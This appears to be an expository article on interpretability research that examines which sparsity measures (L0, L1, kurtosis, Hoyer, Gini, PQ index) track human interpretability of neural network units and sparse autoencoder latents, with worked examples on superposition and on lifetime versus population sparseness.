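# Which measures of representational sparsity track human interpretability

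## What do sparsity and interpretability mean here, and why does one stand in for the other?

A neural network, biological or artificial, represents its inputs through the activity of many units. The representation is sparse when few units are active at a time, or when each unit is active only rarely. It is interpretable to the extent that people can tell what the units stand for. Researchers who study the internals of artificial networks have pursued sparsity in the hope that it would bring interpretability, partly because sparsity is far easier to measure than whether people understand a unit. Whether sparsity is a sound substitute for interpretability depends on how they measure sparsity and what they compare.

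### Units, activations and the activation matrix

A unit is a single coordinate of a representation, such as a neuron in a language model, a channel in an image classifier, one number in a word vector, or a nerve cell recorded with an electrode. Each input gives each unit a value, called its activation, which for a nerve cell is a firing rate. The activation matrix lists these values, with one row per input and one column per unit. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model, so a million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) yield a matrix with a million rows and 512 columns. The sparsity measures that matter here are calculated from this matrix. Some use a row to describe how one input's activation is spread across the units, and others use a column to describe how one unit responds across inputs.

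Sparsity has two other meanings. A network has sparse weights when most of the connections between its units are zero. The number of connections a unit has doesn't determine how often it is active, so a unit with only three incoming connections may still be active on every input. Sparsity can also mean that an explanation is short. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in this sense when it reports that neurons are as sparse a basis as learned features. There, sparsity describes circuits, the sets of components that together produce a behaviour.

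There is no formula for interpretability. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, test for it experimentally because, they argue, nobody can give necessary and sufficient conditions for most natural categories. A unit counts as interpretable if people who have seen some of the inputs that excite it can pick out others that also excite it.

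### Polysemantic units and superposition

Many units do badly on such a test because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Another, in the small Anthropic model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, so a person who looks through the inputs that activate it most strongly can't find a single concept that describes them.

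The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. If each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, a layer of 512 neurons can fit only 512 features at exact right angles to one another, but far more at nearly right angles. When directions aren't exactly at right angles, one active feature makes features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are rare. Two features that are each independently active on one input in a hundred are active together on one in ten thousand, and a nonlinear step in the network can filter out small amounts of interference.

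Elhage and colleagues trained a model to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When every feature was always active, the model kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly zero, it represented more of them, in directions that were not all at right angles. A neuron is one axis of such a space. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, several feature directions have components along each axis, so each neuron responds to several features.

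The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is observed, from superposition, which is a theory of where it comes from. Polysemanticity can occur without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which is about as sparse as a code can get and leaves no room for overlap, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and must handle four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next word. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model gets that context right and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the polysemantic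 neuron.

By late 2026, researchers were disputing the theory. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata attributes the muddled neurons in Inception v1 to architectural faults and weak tools. Cammarata reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to a model's output. They found a neuron adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron, for example, responds to both the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, but adds the name John in both cases. Their result doesn't contradict the older observation, because a neuron can respond to unrelated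 inputs on different occasions without mixing them on any one occasion.

The same dispute shows that the choice of sparsity measure can reverse a comparison between models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, call neurons sparse partly because keeping only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the parts of a model they tested raised its prediction error by just 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in error in 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest model of the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the number needed rose about twentyfold, so the larger models are sparser only when sparsity is measured by share.

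### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features do overlap, the neurons are the wrong axes to read, and one wants a longer list of directions with few in use at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that learns such a list from the activations of the first. In the version of Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, one row of the activation matrix, passes through two steps:

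$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^{T}\mathbf{c}$$

The entries of the code $\mathbf{c}$ are the latents, and there are usually more of them than there are entries in $\mathbf{x}$. Each row of $M$ is the direction that belongs to one latent, scaled to length one. The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, which is how a latent comes to be switched off, and $\mathbf{b}$ shifts the point at which it switches on. The reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is then a sum of directions, each weighted by its latent. Training adjusts $M$ and $\mathbf{b}$ to minimise

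$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \mathbf{c} \rVert_1$$

that is, the squared reconstruction error plus a weight α times the L1 of the code, the sum of its absolute values. What one would like to penalise is the L0, the number of latents that are not zero. A count moves in jumps, however, and gives gradient-based training nothing to follow, whereas L1 falls steadily as a latent shrinks.

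Suppose the activation vector is (1, 1). Two latents that point along the two axes reconstruct it exactly with code values of 1 and 1, which gives an L1 norm of 2. A single latent that points along the diagonal also reconstructs it exactly, but its code value is √2, or about 1.41, so the L1 penalty favours it. Over billions of activations, the penalty moves the latents towards directions that recur in the data, whether or not any neuron lies along them.

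Mathematics gives some reason to expect the features' own directions to emerge. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) starts from a result in compressed sensing, the theory of rebuilding long sparse signals from short measurements. If at most K of N features are active at once, they can be recovered from a layer whose number of dimensions exceeds some constant times K log(N/K). For ten active features out of 131,072, the size of the largest dictionary that Bricken and colleagues trained, K log(N/K) is about 95. The guarantee assumes that the directions are already known, but an SAE has to learn them. Even with known directions, an SAE's one-step encoder falls short of the best possible recovery.

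The loss has no term for meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats recovering a particular structure as a separate outcome from what the objective rewards, and a feature's interpretability as a further claim with its own tests.

### How sparsity became the proxy

The idea came from neuroscience. Around 1960, the vision scientist Horace Barlow proposed that brains represent the world with as few nerve impulses as possible (Sejnowski, 2021, *Horace Barlow*). His *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) went further and argued that perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level neurons out of very many, each standing for something about as complex as what a word names. This combines a claim about how many neurons are active with a claim about what each one means. Recordings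 can test how few are active, but someone still has to say what each neuron responds to.

In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field turned the principle into a function to minimise, the sum of the error in rebuilding an image and a penalty on activity that spreads over many components. They trained 192 components on 16-by-16-pixel patches of nature photographs. Three different penalties, including the absolute value that SAEs now use, gave similar results. Nearly all the components were localised, oriented and tuned to a particular scale, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard dense method, does not produce components like these. Olshausen and Field compared the components with cells but did not test whether people could make sense of them.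 *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) extended the work to codes with more components than the input has dimensions, as most SAEs have.

In *Sparse coding*, Foldiak and Endres (2008) point out that a picture with millions of pixels has relatively few causes, such as the objects in it and their positions, so looking for a few active components is a reasonable way to look for causes. They treat sparseness as a heuristic and deny that it is the ultimate goal of encoding. Researchers later applied the heuristic to word vectors, and in 2023 Cunningham et al. and Bricken et al. applied it to the activations of language models.

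Cost is another large part of why sparsity stands in for interpretability. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues set out to automate human experiments on image networks, one of which cost $12,000. Bricken and colleagues published features from 90 dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 latents, and a panel of volunteers could not read them all. Language models can grade features more cheaply, but only after training. Researchers can compute sparsity at any point in training with one pass over the activation matrix, and because L1 has a gradient, they can train the model to minimize it directly.

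Bricken and colleagues looked for a better metric to guide their work but found none satisfactory. One candidate, a measure of total information, did not generally correlate with how interpretable the features seemed. They relied instead on inspecting features by hand, reconstruction error, toy models with known answers, and feature density, the share of tokens on which a feature fires. They found density very useful, though they said much about the distribution of densities remained unclear.

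### Three kinds of evidence

The statement that sparsity helps interpretability can rest on any of three experiments, and they support different conclusions.

A method comparison tests a sparse method against a dense one. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe 150 features from each of several methods and then predict their activations from the descriptions. In the early layers of a small language model, SAE latents scored far above the raw axes, random directions, PCA and independent component analysis (ICA). The lead shrank with depth. By layer 4 the SAE was about level with ICA, and in the final layer it offered minimal improvement. This kind of result is a reason to choose an SAE over PCA in an early layer, but it doesn't show that sparsity is the cause, because an SAE also has more directions than PCA, allows them to overlap and excludes negative activations.

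In a sweep, researchers keep the method, the data and the size of the code fixed and vary only the pressure towards sparsity, for instance by raising α. A sweep can show how much sparsity to aim for within the range tested. But Cunningham and colleagues found that raising α also worsened reconstruction, so a clearer set of latents may describe less of the network.

A unit correlation compares units within a single network or dictionary. Researchers score the sparsity of each unit and check whether people understand the sparser units better. Only this evidence would justify using sparsity to choose which units to trust without asking people to judge them.

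A comparison between methods can succeed even when the correlation across units fails. In an invented example, two methods each yield six units for the same network, and a panel judges whether each unit is clear.

| Dense method: share of inputs on which the unit is active | Clear to people? | Sparse method: share of inputs on which the unit is active | Clear to people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | no | 4% | yes |
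| 45% | no | 3% | no |
| 50% | yes | 2% | yes |
| 50% | no | 1% | yes |
| 55% | no | 1% | yes |
| 60% | no | 1% | no |

The sparse method produces four clear units and the dense method produces one. Within each method, though, sparsity and clarity have zero correlation: clear and unclear units are both active on an average of 2% of inputs in the sparse method and 50% in the dense one. A heavier penalty might halve the share of inputs on which each sparse unit is active without changing any of the answers, in which case a sweep over penalties would also show no correlation. When all twelve units are pooled, the clear ones are active on 11.6% of inputs on average and the unclear ones on 36.3%. This gap comes entirely from the difference between the methods, but it could be mistaken for evidence that a unit's sparsity predicts its clarity.

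Real units could easily behave like this, because the density of a clean unit depends on how common its subject is. Bricken and colleagues describe a feature for Arabic script. The script makes up 0.13% of their training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. In a collection of Arabic newspapers, a feature for the same script would be active on most of the text and just as easy to name.

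## What does each sparsity formula reward?

L0 and density depend only on whether units are active, L1 depends on how strongly they are active, and several other formulas depend on how unequal the activations are. Therefore, two formulas can rank the same pair of codes in opposite orders. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) lists six ways a good measure should respond when a vector changes, and tests fifteen common measures against them.

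The vector can be a row of the activation matrix (all units on one input) or a column (one unit on all inputs). The measures depend only on the sizes of its entries, not their order. Swapping the activations of a unit for Arabic script and a unit for HTTP requests within a row leaves all fifteen measures unchanged, so none of them depends on what the units respond to.

### Six criteria from the economics of inequality

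Hurley and Rickard describe a vector as sparse when a few entries hold most of the total, much as an economist would call wealth unequal when a few people hold most of it. The economist Hugh Dalton proposed the first four criteria in 1920 for measures of income inequality, and the last two come from earlier work by Rickard and a colleague. Below, $S(c)$ is the sparsity of a vector $c = (c_1, \ldots, c_N)$ with no negative entries, and a higher value means a sparser vector.

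- Robin Hood: moving an amount from a larger entry to a smaller one, without reversing which is larger, lowers sparsity. $S(\ldots, c_i-\alpha, \ldots, c_j+\alpha, \ldots) < S(c)$ whenever $c_i > c_j$ and $0 < \alpha < (c_i-c_j)/2$.
- Scaling: multiplying every entry by the same positive number leaves sparsity unchanged. $S(\alpha c) = S(c)$.
- Rising Tide: adding the same positive amount to every entry lowers sparsity, unless the entries are all equal. $S(c+\alpha) < S(c)$.
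- Cloning: joining the vector to a copy of itself leaves sparsity unchanged. $S(c, c) = S(c)$.
- Bill Gates: once an entry is large enough, any further growth in it raises sparsity. For each $i$ there is a $\beta > 0$ such that $S(\ldots, c_i+\beta+\alpha, \ldots) > S(\ldots, c_i+\beta, \ldots)$ for every $\alpha > 0$.
- Babies: adding an entry of zero raises sparsity. $S(c, 0) > S(c)$.

Some criteria on the list are redundant. For example, Bill Gates follows from Robin Hood and Scaling. Moving half of each smaller entry in [0, 1, 3, 5] to the largest gives [0, 0.5, 1.5, 7]. This increases sparsity because it reverses Robin Hood transfers. Doubling every entry then gives [0, 1, 3, 14], which has the same sparsity by Scaling. The result is the original vector with only its largest entry increased. Moving a different fraction and rescaling to match can produce any other increase. An entry that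 starts out smaller must first overtake the rest, which $\beta$ in the definition ensures. The argument requires at least one other entry above zero, because increasing the only non-zero entry just rescales the vector.

Babies follows from Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning together. By Cloning, five copies of [0, 1, 3, 5] are as sparse as one. If we empty one copy and share its contents equally among the other four, each remaining 1 gains 0.25, each remaining 3 gains 0.75, and so on. These are again Robin Hood transfers in reverse, so they increase sparsity. They leave four copies of [0, 1.25, 3.75, 6.25] and four zeros. Multiplying by 0.8, which by Scaling doesn't change sparsity, gives four copies of [0, 1, 3, 5] and four zeros, or four copies of [0, 1, 3, 5, 0]. By Cloning, these are as sparse as a single copy, so adding a zero to [0, 1, 3, 5] makes it sparser.

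*Mathematics of Sparsity and Entropy* (Pastor, Mora-Jiménez and colleagues, 2015) showed that Rising Tide is also redundant, provided the measure is continuous and ignores the order of the entries. Adding the same amount to every entry is equivalent to a Robin Hood transfer followed by a rescaling. For example, adding 0.5 to each entry of [1, 3, 5] gives [1.5, 3.5, 5.5]. Rescaling that to the original total of 9 gives [1.29, 3, 4.71], the same result as moving 0.29 from the 5 to the 1. Of the six criteria, only Robin Hood, Scaling and Cloning therefore add independent requirements.

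### Five formulas on the same vectors

Besides L0, four measures matter most here. In their formulas, $c_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest entry:

$$L_1=\sum_j c_j, \qquad \text{kurtosis}=\frac{\sum_j c_j^4}{\left(\sum_j c_j^2\right)^2}$$

$$\text{Hoyer}=\frac{\sqrt{N}-L_1/L_2}{\sqrt{N}-1}, \qquad \text{Gini}=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{c_{(k)}}{L_1}\cdot\frac{N-k+\tfrac{1}{2}}{N}$$

$L_2$ is the length of the vector, or the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ratio $L_1/L_2$ is 1 when only one entry is non-zero and $\sqrt{N}$ when all entries are equal. The Hoyer formula rescales this ratio so that a vector with equal entries scores 0 and one with a single non-zero entry scores 1. The Gini index can be calculated more simply by adding up the differences between all pairs of entries and dividing by $N$ times $L_1$. For [0, 1, 3, 5], the six differences are 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 and 2, which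 add up to 17, so the Gini index is 17 / (4 × 9) = 0.472.

Hurley and Rickard reverse L0 and L1 so that a higher value means greater sparsity. For L0, they count zeros instead of non-zeros, and for L1, they put a minus sign in front. Their results with these conventions follow.

| Criterion | L0 | L1 | Kurtosis | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Scaling | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
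| Rising Tide | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cloning | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Bill Gates | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Babies | yes | no | no | yes | yes |

The values below come from applying each operation separately to [0, 1, 3, 5]. L0 and L1 are in their usual form, where lower means sparser.

| Operation | Vector | L0 | L1 | Kurtosis | Hoyer | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | [0, 1, 3, 5] | 3 | 9 | 0.577 | 0.479 | 0.472 |
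| Robin Hood | [0, 2, 3, 4] | 3 | 9 | 0.420 | 0.329 | 0.361 |
| Scaling | [0, 2, 6, 10] | 3 | 18 | 0.577 | 0.479 | 0.472 |
| Rising Tide | [1, 2, 4, 6] | 4 | 13 | 0.483 | 0.278 | 0.327 |
| Cloning | [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5] | 6 | 18 | 0.289 | 0.370 | 0.472 |
| Bill Gates | [0, 1, 3, 20] | 3 | 24 | 0.952 | 0.815 | 0.646 |
| Babies | [0, 0, 1, 3, 5] | 3 | 9 | 0.577 | 0.578 | 0.578 |

The Robin Hood transfer doesn't change L0 or L1. L0 stays at 3 because no unit switches on or off, and L1 stays at 9 because the total is unchanged. Hoyer and Gini both fall sharply. When the largest entry grows from 5 to 20, the vector becomes more concentrated, but L1 moves in the wrong direction, rising from 9 to 24.

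Kurtosis falls correctly in this example, but a measure fails a criterion if it goes wrong on any vector. In [0.3, 1, 2], moving 0.01 from the middle entry to the smallest gives [0.31, 0.99, 2], and kurtosis rises from 0.656 to 0.659. The fourth powers in the numerator come almost entirely from the 2, so the transfer lowers the numerator by only 0.2%, while it lowers the denominator by 0.5%. In general, a small transfer between entries $a$ and $b$ lowers kurtosis only if $a^2+ab+b^2$ exceeds the sum of fourth powers divided by the sum of squares. When one entry dwarfs all the others, this condition fails for any two entries below about 58% of the largest. Kurtosis thus rewards a tall peak, and evening out the activity beneath the peak can raise it further. (Statisticians usually subtract the mean before computing kurtosis and include a factor of $N$. The version here does neither.)

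L0 has a tick under Babies because that version counts zeros. Autoencoder researchers instead report the number of non-zeros, which stays at 3 when a zero is added, so their version doesn't meet Babies. A third version, the share of entries that are non-zero, meets both Babies and Cloning. The number and share of non-zeros pointed in opposite directions for the Gemma 3 models.

Much of the disagreement between formulas disappears when units are either on or off. If $k$ of $N$ units are active at the same strength, the Gini index is $1-k/N$, which is the share of inactive units. Kurtosis is $1/k$, and Hoyer is $(\sqrt{N}-\sqrt{k})/(\sqrt{N}-1)$. All three then rank codes of a given length in the same order as L0, but on very different scales. With 100 units, going from 50 active to 10 raises Gini from 0.50 to 0.90 and Hoyer from 0.33 to 0.76, but kurtosis only from 0.02 to 0.10. About half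 of the range of kurtosis lies in the step from two active units to one, which raises it from 0.5 to 1. Hurley and Rickard saw the same pattern in random vectors of zeros and ones, and they warned that someone optimising kurtosis would get little indication of progress until the vector was already quite sparse.

Gini has the opposite weakness in a long code. Suppose a dictionary has 131,072 latents, with either 100 or 10 active at equal strength. Gini is 0.9992 with 100 active and 0.9999 with 10, while Hoyer is 0.975 and 0.994. A person would have ten times as many active latents to read in the first case, and L0 is ten times as large, but Gini and Hoyer barely differ.

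### Errors in the published tables

Because the criteria depend on one another, they can also be used to check tables of results, and several tables contain errors. The 2008 preprint lists the ratio $L_2/L_1$ as satisfying Robin Hood and Scaling but not Rising Tide. As shown above, that combination is impossible for a continuous measure. It also conflicts with the preprint's own result for Hoyer, since Hoyer rises and falls with $L_2/L_1$ when the number of entries is fixed. Adding 0.5 to each entry of [1, 3, 5] lowers the ratio from 0.657 to 0.637 and Hoyer from 0.288 to 0.222. The preprint's proof attaches a factor of $N$ to the wrong sum. With that corrected, adding a positive constant to every entry lowers the ratio for every vector whose entries are not all equal.

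Some of the preprint's examples and verdicts also need care. Its example of cloning [0, 1, 3, 5] is [0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 5], which contains only one 3 and one 5. A true clone leads to the same verdicts for L0, L1, kurtosis and Hoyer. The inequality in its Rising Tide example points the wrong way. The preprint also lists an entropy measure as failing Scaling, although that measure first divides the vector by its norm, so scale can't affect it. Hoyer is marked as satisfying Babies, but a vector with one non-zero entry scores exactly 1 however many entries it has, so adding a zero can't raise its score.

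Other papers contain similar errors. *Research on Sparsity Measures for Rotating Machinery Health Monitoring* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to two measures engineers use to detect worn bearings. Its table lists negative entropy as satisfying Robin Hood and Scaling but not Bill Gates, which contradicts both the theorem and the paper's own text. Pastor and colleagues say that L0 satisfies Robin Hood, but their definition requires a strict change, and L0 is the same for [0, 1, 3, 5] and [0, 2, 3, 4].

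Whether a measure satisfies Cloning often depends on a seemingly minor constant, which makes verdicts on this criterion especially fragile. Pastor and colleagues multiply kurtosis by $N$, and this version satisfies Cloning, giving 2.31 for both [0, 1, 3, 5] and its clone. They also use a variant of the Gini index that divides by $N+1$ instead of the usual $N$. This variant fails Cloning because it rises from 0.378 to 0.420 when the same vector is cloned.

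### What L1 rewards in training

L1 has the worst record of the five, yet it is the penalty used to train the autoencoders described earlier. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pruning Deep Neural Networks from a Sparsity Perspective* that any measure built from a single norm, including L1, fails Scaling because a norm grows in proportion to the vector. They recommend a ratio of two norms, in which the scale cancels.

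If an SAE's encoder and decoder have separate weights, training can lower the L1 penalty without making fewer latents active. Halving every activation and doubling the length of its decoder direction halves L1 but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Repeating this brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero, while the same latents stay active on the same inputs. The usual remedy is to fix the length of every direction at one, as in the formulas of Cunningham and colleagues. Multiplying each activation by the length of its direction before adding them up would also work, because the rescaling doesn't change that product.

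With lengths fixed, L1 is a much better measure than its record suggests. When the active directions are at right angles to one another, the $L_2$ of the code equals the length of the reconstruction. Keeping the reconstruction accurate therefore keeps $L_2$ nearly constant, so the only way to lower L1 is to lower $L_1/L_2$, which is the same as raising Hoyer. In the earlier example of the activation vector (1, 1), both codes had an $L_2$ of √2, so L1 was lower for the more concentrated one. The concentration comes from L1 and the reconstruction error together, not from L1 alone.

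Some distortion remains, because the penalty also pulls down the activations of latents that ought to be active. Consider one latent whose correct activation is $a$, with a direction of length one and at right angles to the others. Training chooses the activation $c$ that minimises

$$(a-c)^2+\alpha c$$

and the minimum is at $c = a-\alpha/2$, or at zero if $a$ is smaller than $\alpha/2$. Every active latent therefore ends up too low by the same amount. This effect is called shrinkage.

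Suppose the correct code is [0, 1, 3, 5] and $\alpha$ is 1. The trained code is [0, 0.5, 2.5, 4.5]. L1 falls from 9 to 7.5, although the same three latents are active. Hoyer and Gini are unaffected by rescaling, but subtracting a constant changes the ratios between activations, so Hoyer rises from 0.479 to 0.550 and Gini from 0.472 to 0.517. The weakest latent doesn't switch off, and L0 doesn't drop to 2, until $\alpha$ reaches 2. Someone who raises $\alpha$ and tracks L1, Hoyer or Gini will therefore record a gain in sparsity well before any latent switches off. A person who judges a latent by its most strongly activating inputs may notice no change, because subtracting the same amount from each activation leaves those inputs in the same order.

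### Measures that meet all six criteria can still disagree

The preprint concluded that the Gini index alone meets all six criteria. In the journal version, Hurley and Rickard (2009) added a second, the pq-mean. It divides one kind of average of the entries by another:

$$-\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j c_j^p\right)^{1/p}\Big/\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_j c_j^q\right)^{1/q}, \qquad p \le 1,\; q > 1$$

The PQ index of Diao and colleagues is this quantity plus one, where $p$ can be any positive number smaller than $q$. They use it to estimate how many of a network's weights one can remove. The index satisfies Scaling because it uses a ratio, Cloning because it uses averages instead of sums, and Robin Hood because $p$ is smaller than $q$, which makes the numerator shrink faster than the denominator as the vector becomes more concentrated.

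With $p=1$ and $q=2$, the PQ index is $1-L_1/(\sqrt{N}L_2)$. Hoyer is this index multiplied by $\sqrt{N}/(\sqrt{N}-1)$, which makes its maximum exactly 1. The PQ index of [0, 1, 3, 5] is 0.239 before and after cloning, and Hoyer fails Cloning only because its multiplier changes with $N$. This one failure is too small to matter at the sizes of real dictionaries, since the multiplier falls from 2 for four entries to 1.046 for 512 and 1.003 for 131,072.

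Sheng, Zhang and Diao (2025), in *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective*, interpret this version of the PQ index geometrically. It is half the squared distance between the vector, scaled to length one, and the vector of length one whose entries are all equal. They also prove that the index never exceeds the Gini index of the same vector.

Maronidis, Chatzilari and colleagues (2016), in *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity*, found infinitely many measures that meet all six criteria. Each measure is computed by raising the difference between each pair of entries to a power $p$, adding up the results, and dividing by $N$ times the sum of the entries' $p$-th powers. A power of 1 gives the Gini index, and a power of 2 gives one minus the Treves–Rolls index, a measure from neuroscience.

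These measures don't all agree. In [1, 1, 1, 5], one unit is strongly active and the rest are weakly active, while in [0, 1, 3, 4], one unit is inactive and two are strongly active. Both have an L1 norm of 8.

| Vector | L0 | Kurtosis | Hoyer | PQ index (1, 2) | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1, 5] | 4 | 0.801 | 0.488 | 0.244 | 0.375 |
| [0, 1, 3, 4] | 3 | 0.500 | 0.431 | 0.216 | 0.438 |

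Gini and L0 rank the second vector as sparser, while kurtosis, Hoyer and the PQ index rank the first as sparser. Gini and the PQ index both meet every criterion, so the criteria can't determine which vector is sparser. They fix the order of two vectors only when a series of Robin Hood transfers, rescalings and similar operations can turn one into the other, and no such series exists here.

Testing the measures against an outside purpose can settle the question. Maronidis and colleagues tested them on signal recovery. They generated vectors of 100 numbers, 10 to 60 of them non-zero, compressed each into fewer numbers by random mixing, and then searched for the sparsest vector that fitted the compressed version. They repeated this with powers from 1 to 10. Powers between 2 and 7 usually recovered the original most accurately, and the Gini index was never the best choice. In *Sparse Sources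 Are Separated Sources*, Rickard used the task of separating mixed signals instead, and concluded that sparse sources are separable "as long as you use the correct measure". Hurley and Rickard report that the Gini index did well on that task. The best measure differed between the two tasks, and neither task involved people trying to understand a unit.

### Do rules about wealth suit neural codes?

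The criteria assume that all entries are measured on the same scale. Robin Hood, for example, compares the amount one entry loses with the amount another gains. But an activation of 5 in one unit need not be comparable with an activation of 5 in another, unless something like directions of equal length puts them on one scale. Maronidis and colleagues call such comparability indispensable and admit that real data often lack it. They propose subtracting each coordinate's mean over the data set and dividing by its standard deviation. This suits a dense signal better than an SAE. A latent that is active at strength 10 on one input in a hundred has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of about 1, so its inactive value changes from 0 to about −0.1. L0 counts nonzero entries, so it would then count every inactive latent as active.

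Whether the Robin Hood criterion is desirable depends on why one wants sparsity. It is reasonable if the aim is for one or two latents to account for most of an activation vector. But someone who has to read every active latent has three to read for either [0, 1, 3, 5] or [0, 2, 3, 4], so for that purpose the two vectors should score equally, as they do under L0.

Measures that ignore scale rate even very weak activity as dense if it is evenly spread. Maronidis and colleagues give the example of a vector whose five entries all equal one ten-billionth, which they consider not sparse at all. If this activity is noise in an effectively silent layer, a neuroscientist would hardly call it a dense code. When every entry is exactly zero, the ratio measures are undefined. Diao and colleagues note that their index has no value for such a vector, which is sparse if judged by the number of active entries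 but dense if judged by how evenly the energy is distributed. All-zero vectors occur in practice because some latents never fire on a given text.

Rising Tide makes a unit's score depend on its background activity. A nerve cell that fires at rates of 1, 2, 4 and 6 for four pictures has a Gini index of 0.327, while one that fires at 0, 1, 3 and 5 has an index of 0.472. Both cells rank the pictures in the same order, with the same differences between firing rates. If people judge a cell by which pictures make it fire most, they have no reason to find the second cell clearer.

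Cloning is the most disputed of the six. Hurley and Rickard call it "somewhat controversial" and allow that some applications don't need it. They argue that a measure of sparsity should settle as one draws more numbers from the same source. In an experiment with random numbers from a Poisson distribution, kurtosis, Hoyer and Gini did settle, although kurtosis without the factor of $N$ settles at zero because it halves when the amount of data doubles.

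The sampling argument works well for columns. A unit's responses to a million tokens are a sample from its responses to all text, and doubling the sample shouldn't change how sparse we judge the unit to be. Density meets this requirement, but a raw count of the inputs on which the unit is active does not. The argument is weaker for rows, because a row includes every unit rather than a sample of them, and the designer of the network or dictionary chose how many there are. Duplicating every latent in a dictionary leaves each row's Gini index unchanged but doubles the number of active latents a person has to read. The person learns nothing new from exact duplicates, but duplicates that differ slightly may each need their own explanation.

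The Babies criterion, which requires that adding zeros increase sparsity, causes a similar problem when researchers compare dictionaries of different sizes. Adding four latents that never fire to [0, 1, 3, 5] raises Gini from 0.472 to 0.736 and Hoyer from 0.479 to 0.715, although the same three latents are active, with the same activations. A large dictionary full of dead latents can therefore score as much sparser than a small one even if the latents that fire are identical.

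## How do lifetime and population sparseness differ?

Population sparseness measures how unevenly the units respond to one input, while lifetime sparseness measures how unevenly one unit responds across inputs. The same sparsity formula gives population sparseness when applied to a row of the activation matrix and lifetime sparseness when applied to a column. To describe a whole network, researchers average the row scores or the column scores.

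Population sparseness helps someone explain how a network represents one sentence, because there are fewer active units to look at. Someone naming a unit benefits instead from lifetime sparseness, since the name has fewer inputs to cover. Interpretability tests mostly ask people to judge units, so they depend more on lifetime sparseness. Yet papers on autoencoders usually report average L0, the average number of active units per input, which measures population sparseness.

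### Three matrices with the same L0

Each matrix below has four inputs (rows), four units (columns) and four active entries of strength 1.

$$
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{identity}}
\qquad
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{single-unit}}
\qquad
\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{single-input}}
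$$

All three matrices have an average L0 of 1. In the identity matrix, each input activates its own unit. In the single-unit matrix, one unit is active on every input and the other three are dead. In the single-input matrix, all four units are active on the first input and inactive on the rest.

The single-unit matrix is population-sparse but not lifetime-sparse, because each input activates only one unit, but that same unit responds equally to every input. The single-input matrix is the reverse, because each unit responds to only one input, but that same input activates every unit.

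Sparsity measures ignore the order of the entries, so a row's score doesn't depend on which columns its entries are in. Shuffling the entries within each row of the identity matrix can produce the single-unit matrix without changing any row's score. Similarly, shuffling within columns can produce the single-input matrix without changing any column's score.

Average density can't separate the matrices either. Let $b_{ti}$ be 1 if unit $i$ is active on input $t$ and 0 otherwise, with $T$ inputs and $N$ units. The density of unit $i$ is the average of $b_{ti}$ over inputs, so the average density is

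$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} b_{ti}\right)=\frac1N\cdot\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_{ti}\right)=\frac{\text{average } L_0}{N}$$

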